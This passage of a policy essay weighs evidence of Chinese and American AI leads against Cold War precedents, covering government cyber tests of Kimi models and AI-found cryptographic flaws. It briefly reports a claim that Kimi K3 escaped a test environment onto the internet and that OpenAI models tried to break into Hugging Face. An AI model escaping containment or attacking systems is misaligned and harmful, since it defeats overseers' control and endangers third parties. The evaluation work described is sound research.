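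A week later, Milley clarified that in a "limited, narrow sense" the Chinese test was not a Sputnik moment, because the United States had worked on hypersonic missiles for years, whereas Sputnik had been entirely new in 1957. Bertuca (2021), in *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*, reports that Milley saw a shift in world power only when he considered the test together with China's other military advances over forty years.

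Other experts disagreed about how much the test mattered. *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021) quotes Michael Griffin, a former head of Pentagon research, calling it "a really big deal", but Admiral Charles Richard, the commander of American nuclear forces, said he was not surprised. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought China was almost certainly worried about a breakthrough in American missile defence. On that view, China wanted a way around an American strength, and the test did not show that it had moved ahead.

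Funding for American hypersonic weapons rose after the test, but it had already been rising. Before the test, the Pentagon had requested $3.2 billion for hypersonic research for fiscal year 2021 and $3.8 billion for 2022, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Updates to CRS Reports*. DOT&E's *CRS Report* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, put the request at nearly $5 billion by July 2022. The request reached $6.9 billion for 2025, then fell to $3.9 billion for 2026, close to the $3.8 billion requested before the test.

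The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) adds that Congress had ordered faster development in its defence law for fiscal year 2019, well before the Chinese launch. As of August 2025, the Pentagon still had no "programme of record" for a hypersonic weapon, meaning no formal commitment to buy one. The Missile Defense Agency also requested less for defence against such weapons for fiscal year 2026 (about $201 million) than for 2022 ($248 million).

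The United States first proposed buying hypersonic missiles in large numbers in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, almost five years after the test. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency*, reports that the Navy alone wants 4,500 intermediate-range missiles by 2031, for $10.1 billion. These missiles differ from the Chinese weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon has shifted money towards shorter-range gliders for regional wars and that, unlike China and Russia, the United States is not known to be developing any for nuclear warheads.

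At first the test resembled the Soviet missile launch of August 1957, a serious threat that the public could not observe and the rival could describe as it liked. Milley's confirmation removed most of the doubt that a weapons test had taken place, but no new institution followed. This suggests that a lack of verification was not the main obstacle. American officials believed they were already working on the same technology, and China could already reach American cities with ordinary nuclear missiles, so the test added to a familiar danger. An AI weapon would have the same difficulty prompting a new institution if the Pentagon were developing a similar one.

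### Uncrewed weapons on parade

On 3 September 2025 China held a military parade in Beijing for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. It included uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, among them four-legged machines nicknamed "robot wolves". The aircraft went past on trucks, so spectators could see that China had built the airframes, or at least full-size models, but not whether the aircraft could choose a route or a target, a limitation shared by Cold War parades.

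In November 2025 the Chinese air force released footage of a GJ-11 stealth attack drone flying beside a crewed J-20 fighter. The footage is good evidence that the drone can fly in formation, but it does not show whether software, a pilot on the ground or the crew of another aircraft was controlling it.

The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) says that China is accelerating its development of military AI, and that its armed forces are quickly applying lessons about autonomous platforms from the war in Ukraine to their organisation and training. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) highlights the report's further judgment that Beijing has been catching up in generative AI. These statements describe effort and direction, but do not identify any system that would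 amount to a demonstrated lead.

In April 2024 DARPA announced that AI had flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. A Chinese drone that did well against a human pilot would be impressive, but it would only match the American result.

### Telling AI from a pilot or a script

A drone can fly the same way whether a person steers it by radio, engineers program its whole route in advance, or onboard software decides what to do as the situation changes. A video of a successful flight is consistent with all three, particularly if its makers chose the best of many attempts.

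Drone swarms are also hard to judge. Companies regularly fly thousands of drones in light shows, with each drone using satellite navigation to follow a precomputed path, so the size of a swarm is poor evidence of intelligence. A more informative test would be to shoot down a fifth of the swarm and see whether the remaining drones divide up the work again.

Observers could tell the three methods apart by jamming the radio link, which would defeat a remote pilot, and by moving the targets or obstacles without warning, which would defeat a script.

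| Interference | Remote pilot | Scripted route | AI on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam the radio link | Loses control | Carries on | Carries on |
| Move the targets without warning | Adapts | Fails | Adapts |
| Do both at once | Fails | Fails | Can adapt |

Only the combination is convincing, and even then there are exceptions. Both sides in Ukraine have controlled drones through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. Heat-seeking missiles have been able to chase moving targets without a radio link since the 1950s. So the test would also need a complicated task, such as telling real vehicles from decoys that the drone had never seen.

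A drone's reaction time can also help show whether a person is flying it. A signal travels about 72,000 kilometres up to a geostationary satellite and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. A distant pilot using such a satellite needs one trip for the picture and another for the command, so the delay is almost half a second, plus any time to think. If a drone regularly responded faster than that, nobody could be flying it over that link. An observer would still have to rule out a pilot a few kilometres away, who would have no such delay.

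China has little reason to let foreigners jam its exercises. Foreign forces can still watch from a distance and record radio traffic, but they might not want to publish what they collect, as with the secret programme discussed earlier.

Combat would be stronger proof than a test, because the enemy picks the conditions. An opponent would routinely jam, hide and use decoys, and could examine the processors in any wreckage. But if Chinese drones were fighting American or Taiwanese forces, Washington would be responding to a war, and it would be almost impossible to tell how much of the response was due to AI. Chinese-made drones in someone else's war would be a clearer demonstration, because Americans could see how they performed under fire without being at war themselves.

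### The joint test of Kimi K3

Hacking is the military use of AI that governments already measure. Testers can give Chinese and American models identical tasks, run them many times and count the successes. Nobody outside China can run comparable tests on a Chinese drone carried on a truck. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities on 23 July 2026, before the model's weights were public.

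The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 security flaws, all discovered after 2023, in a component of Google's Chrome browser. Models earn credit for reaching intermediate stages, and the most serious result is full control of the target. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 achieved full control on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 76 percent for the leading American models and 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

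This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If a model has probability p of succeeding on each of 41 independent tasks, the chance that it fails them all is (1 − p)^41, which is below 5 percent when p is above about 7 percent. K3's real success rate on tasks of this type was therefore probably under 7 percent, compared with 49 percent for the American models. Many of the disputed leads on Arena are much less clear.

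For the second test, the two institutes used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, and they estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious ExploitBench result | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |
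| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 attempts | Up to 7 in 10 | Not reported |

K3's one complete attack raises its average. The other nine attempts reached about step 15 on average, less than halfway. But one success was enough for UK AISI and CAISI to conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if somebody tells it to and gives it a way in.

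### What the tests leave out

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. Nobody was defending it, models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what any of the models could do to a bank or a ministry. These differences matter less for the ranking, since every model had the same advantages.

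The conditions of K3's testing are a better reason for caution about the ranking. It took only some of the usual tests because of how it was hosted. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis of earlier open models from the same month, reports that the institute probably underestimated them slightly because it did not try to tune its set-up to each one. Such a small handicap could explain a gap of a few steps in the network, but hardly a score of 0 against 20.

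*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests that the security company Irregular ran on its own copy of the model. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one of the company's test suites. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that suite at the end of 2025, and closed models first succeeded in early 2026. On the hardest suite, which uses real software, K3 made progress but solved nothing. Irregular concluded that the best closed models still had a clear advantage.

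The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to find out the most they could do, and this choice affects how to read the result more than any other. The public gets versions with those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore fairly measures what each country's laboratories had built, but not what a criminal could use. K3 might well have been more useful than the American models to someone without special access.

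### American dominance or Chinese danger

Six days before the assessment came out, David Sacks called K3's coding results "concerning". But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the cyber results as evidence of American dominance in AI. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that the cyber results challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models.

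Lutnick was right about hacking, but the tests could not support a claim about AI as a whole. Hacking was one of K3's weakest areas, while programming was one of its strongest. In its analysis earlier that month, UK AISI had warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

Three weeks later, on 13 August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used the same assessment in a letter to Lutnick to argue that the country was in danger. He quoted the finding about K3's safeguards and cited a report that K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

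Lutnick was concerned with which country's models were better, and Khanna with what people could do with a model that anyone could download. K3 thus implied some danger at home without putting China ahead. Sputnik had implied danger at home and also put the Soviet Union ahead, so Eisenhower's officials had no reply as simple as Lutnick's.

American AI models also posed a hacking danger. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, the same week as the assessment.

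Khanna's letter also raises the question of whether CAISI would announce a Chinese lead if it found one. CAISI had lost two leaders. Collin Burns left in April after four days, and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain public reports that the government had blocked CAISI from publishing some of its assessments. A letter from the opposition does not prove this happened, but if it did, CAISI's silence would be weak evidence that American models were still ahead, and the British half of the partnership would matter more.

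### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hardest network

By the end of the year, a Chinese model had reached a level previously held only by closed American models. UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with better security. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On the second, where the model had to start from outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never did, although it came within two steps of completing the attack.

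UK AISI called China's model and Mythos 5 comparable. With only ten attempts each, differences of one success could easily be due to chance. Mythos 5 was also no longer America's best model. A newspaper could still have reported that China's model won both rounds.

K3.1 Pro was still far behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models on the third network, which had no deliberate weakness and where a security review had found no known way in. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed in all twelve of their attempts, while the GPT-6 Astra models broke in on every run they completed.

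Moonshot may have been able to release a model that was better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent; K3 scored 33 percent. The lost 9.5 points would probably not have closed the gap on the third network, but outsiders can test only the model that a company releases.

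If the results on that third network had been reversed, with a Chinese model breaking in every time and every American model failing, they would have been stronger evidence of a lead than anything at the Beijing parade. Foreign testers would have seen it happen, copying could not have explained it, and any company with a network would have understood the threat.

A real attack would frighten more people but prove less about AI. The Department of War says that Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon campaign infiltrated critical American infrastructure in 2024 and showed that they could disrupt the armed forces in a conflict. Americans have already seen a serious Chinese cyber threat, then, that can be explained without AI. To prove a Chinese lead in AI after a worse intrusion, investigators would have to establish that China was responsible and that a model had done work that neither skilled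 people nor American models could do. Hackers usually try to leave little evidence of either.

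## Why either side might hide or exaggerate what its AI can do

Foreign testers could examine Kimi K3 because Moonshot sold access to it and then published its weights. A company or ministry with a stronger system might do neither. The absence of a demonstrated Chinese lead is therefore good evidence that no lead exists only if China would want to demonstrate one. Political scientists have studied the same choice of whether to reveal or hide a capability in the case of weapons.

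### When states reveal a weapon

Some weapons and sensors work best when the other side doesn't know about them. Green and Long call these "clandestine capabilities" in their *International Security* article *Conceal or Reveal?*. Their historical case is American antisubmarine warfare in the Cold War. A navy that can secretly follow an enemy's missile submarines could sink them early in a war. The enemy can build quieter submarines or keep them closer to home if the navy reveals this ability, but as long as it stays secret, the enemy will go on believing its submarines are safe and bargain accordingly.

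*Invisible Doomsday Machines*, an earlier essay by Green and Long (2017), opens with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country. The Soviets have not yet announced the machine, so it deters nobody.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, describes Green and Long's article as a challenge to the view of most earlier scholars that states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue that, in a long peacetime rivalry, states are most likely to reveal a capability that they could replace and that the rival would struggle to counter. A state that could do the same job another way loses less if the rival neutralises the method it has shown.

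The rival might also copy what it sees. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), a later exchange between Allison, Herzog and colleagues, discusses this separate danger. Evan Montgomery's *Signals of Strength* (2020) covers the opposite motive, which is to demonstrate capabilities to shape how others perceive a country's military power. A state can also disclose something to mislead. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken notes that concealment delays a rival's response, while partial disclosure can provoke the rival into spending money on defences against something it only half understands.

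These scholars wrote about weapons, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| AI capability | Could the owner replace it? | Could a rival counter it? | Could a rival copy it? | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a widely used cipher | Seldom | Yes, by changing ciphers | Perhaps, once it knows that a weakness exists | Hide it |
| A stock of unknown software flaws | Partly, by finding more | Yes, by fixing them | Yes | Hide it |
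| A drone swarm that works under jamming | Partly | Partly, with other weapons | Slowly | Show the result and hide the method |
| A model that is better at programming | Yes, with the next model | No | Probably within months | Sell access and keep the weights |
| A proof of a famous theorem | Not necessary | No | Anyone can read it | Publish it |

Copying matters more for AI than for submarines, because just knowing that something is possible helps a competitor. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek still reproduced much of the model's ability in about four months.

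### Why a codebreaker stays silent

A country would have the clearest reason to hide an AI that can break codes. Factoring a 617-digit number, as in the earlier example, would be a nearly perfect demonstration, but every bank, ministry and army would then know to change its encryption. They could switch to ciphers based on different mathematics without knowing how the attack worked.

Britain faced this problem in the Second World War, when its codebreakers were reading German Enigma messages. Before attacking a convoy they had found through a decrypted message, British commanders often sent a reconnaissance plane within sight of its crews, so that the Germans would blame the plane. The government kept the codebreaking secret until the 1970s.

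Britain also hid a lead in mathematics. In 1973 Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, devised the encryption method now known as RSA. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached it independently and published it in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's work only in 1997, so for more than twenty years nearly everyone thought Americans had been first.

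A simple calculation shows how long silence pays. Suppose that reading a rival's messages is worth V a year, and that every year there is a chance h that the secret ends, either because the rival changes ciphers or because someone else publishes the weakness. The secret will last 1/h years on average. If R is the political gain from announcing it, the state should announce only if:

R > V / h

The political gain would have to be worth more than ten years of secret reading if h is 10 percent, and more than two years if h is 50 percent. The formula leaves out messages that a state can record now and read later, even if the rival has since changed ciphers. It also leaves out the danger to a state that relies on the same cipher, since others may find the weakness and the state cannot easily replace the cipher everywhere without attracting attention.

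### The cryptography findings of 2026

American companies had to make this choice in 2026. In July they could safely be open. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

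The companies handled other findings privately. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

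The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that in mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, as Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had asked for a pause, and that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports.

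The government published two notices on 2 December that were hard to reconcile. In one, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares the two notices.

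Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Each company's researchers, working independently, had been testing unreleased models when they discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. According to the companies, these flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which the US government wants everyone to adopt. They also said they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. But they withheld the names of the affected ciphers, the methods they had used, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

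Defenders learned from this partial disclosure that they should hurry, while a foreign laboratory learned that there was something to find but not where to look. Because the companies had withheld the details to reduce the danger, outsiders could not check the claim, and many assumed the worst. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation online that RSA was broken or that banks were days from being vulnerable. Two people familiar with the findings had told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites.

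The companies' reasons for speaking fit the formula. Two laboratories had independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third was likely to do the same and the secret was unlikely to last. The joint statement noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". It also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

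A Chinese company with the same finding would have less freedom to publish it. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid anyone to give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, one of the most serious software flaws of the decade, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

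These rules cover flaws in products and may not apply to a weakness in the underlying mathematics. But after the Alibaba case, a Chinese laboratory that broke a cipher would probably tell the government first. Officials could then keep the discovery secret and use it. There is no public sign that this has happened, but there would be none if the secret had been kept. The Chinese lead most harmful to the United States may therefore be among the hardest to detect.

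### Why Chinese companies publish

Most Chinese AI companies have had strong reasons to show what they can do. A foreign business that would never send its data to a server in China can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Developers who build on the model get used to it, and some later pay for the company's other services. Downloads and independent test results also help a young company raise money, because investors do not have to rely on the company's own claims about the model's quality.

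When a company publishes a model's weights, rivals can study the model, copy its methods and build on it, as several American companies have done with Kimi. A company that is behind loses little this way, since the leaders already have something better, but a company in first place would be giving away its advantage. Chinese companies therefore have less commercial reason to publish weights as they approach the frontier, and they might become less willing to do so just as one of them takes the lead.

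Some Chinese labs already withhold the weights of their best models or delay releasing them. In mid-November 2026 Alibaba, which built much of its reputation on open models, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Moonshot still releases the weights of its best models, but it sold access to K3 for eleven days first, and to K3.1 Pro for twelve. Any of Alibaba's competitors could have made the same decision for ordinary business reasons, so Qwen4-Max is not evidence of state secrecy.

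On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

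If the rules applied to a new open-weight release, even a simplified licensing process would let officials learn about a powerful model before foreigners could download it, and they could refuse permission. The effect would depend on how they used that power, and Xi Jinping had said only three months earlier that China would encourage open source.

However, the draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could keep the weights of its best model in China and still let Americans use it. That would be weaker evidence of the model's abilities than downloadable weights, but much stronger than an announcement.

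### American models that outsiders cannot see

American secrecy also makes it harder to compare the two countries' AI. Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally by February 2026, but released it only in April, to a limited group. Government cybersecurity specialists were among the first users, and their results seriously worried people in the administration, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*.

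Comparing only public models could misidentify the leader, as the scores from the earlier discussion of lag illustrate. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, public American models did not reach 158.2 until late April 2026, while one analyst put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 161. If a Chinese company had released a model that scored 159 in mid-March, it would have beaten every public American model. It would still have trailed the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had internally, assuming that version was about as capable as the one released in April.

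Chinese companies test their models privately too, so a fair comparison has to allow for both delays:

gap between completed models = gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

If Anthropic released a model six weeks after finishing it and Moonshot released one two weeks after finishing it, the release dates would make Anthropic's lead look four weeks shorter than it was. At least 38 days passed between the completion of Mythos Preview and even its limited release. Few companies publish when they finish their models, so outsiders can't reliably correct for these delays.

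Government intervention has lengthened some delays in releasing American models. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the administration also briefly barred foreigners from using Mythos, including some of its inventors. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

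The public may know of only some of these cases. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA's scrutiny is "like a secret regulatory regime". If so, officials partly decide which American models the public sees, and the best of those could fall further behind the best that exist without any announcement.

A Chinese model might then outperform every publicly released model and cause a shock that the facts did not justify. American officials could say that a San Francisco company had a better unreleased model, but most people could not check the claim. If the government thought it was safe, the company could release the model and settle the matter.

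The United States was in a similar position in 1957. In September 1956, more than a year before Sputnik, an Army Jupiter-C rocket flew over 5,000 kilometres with a dummy top stage. With a live one, it could probably have put a small satellite into orbit. That unused ability did not soften the reaction to Sputnik, because only the Soviets had a satellite in orbit.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

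Governments and companies also exaggerate, and their listeners may have reasons to believe them. A Chinese company wants customers to think its model is the best in the world. An American official who wants a bigger budget, or a company that wants lighter regulation, can use an alarming account of Chinese progress. But some Chinese companies have a reason to understate what their models can do, because alarming Washington makes sanctions more likely. In the 1950s, exaggeration and poor information twice convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union was ahead in a type of weapon, or soon would be, when it was actually behind.

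At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 Bisons, the NATO name for a new Soviet heavy bomber. According to the usual account, there were only 18, and ten were counted twice because they flew past the stands, circled out of sight and came back with the other eight. American analysts combined sightings like this with guesses about factory output, and some forecast as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. Senator Stuart Symington led hearings on the "bomber gap" in 1956, and Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested.

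The U-2 spy plane first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, and its photographs of air bases showed far fewer Bison bombers than the US Air Force had assumed. Intelligence analysts lowered their forecasts of Soviet bomber numbers over the next few years. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers, well below the American total.

Sputnik prompted the second scare. In late 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these estimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei later recalled asking him how he could say that when the country had only a few. By Sergei's account, Khrushchev replied that what mattered was what the Americans believed. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" and won the 1960 presidential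 election.

Aerial photographs were slower to end this scare. The U-2 had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so believers in the missiles could argue that they were where no plane had flown. A Soviet missile shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights over Soviet territory. That August an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more of the country than all the U-2 flights together. Analysts used more satellite photographs and other intelligence to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 missile launchers by September 1961. This was probably still too high, since the Soviets only ever deployed four R-7s as missiles.

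The public learned that there was no missile gap later than officials did, partly because Eisenhower kept the U-2 photographs secret. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the White House disowned the remark. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, finally declared in a speech that October that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. By then Kennedy had already sped up American missile programs. Khrushchev's bluff had helped provoke this build-up, which left the Soviet Union further behind.

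These scares mostly increased spending on existing weapons, so they were not Sputnik-style triggers. But they show that a government can react strongly to a lead that does not exist. Poor information about AI could have the same effect. Someone who knew only that K3 had taken first place in one coding ranking might well have concluded that China was ahead in AI generally. The joint American and British tests partly corrected that impression within a week of the model's release.

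That took much less time than the five years between the Moscow air show and the first Corona film, because the testers had access to the model. If Alibaba or Moonshot kept its best system entirely private, CAISI would be like the Air Force analysts of 1955, estimating a rival's strength from what the rival chose to show. When anyone can use a model, the government can publish its findings without revealing a secret source of intelligence, such as a spy plane.
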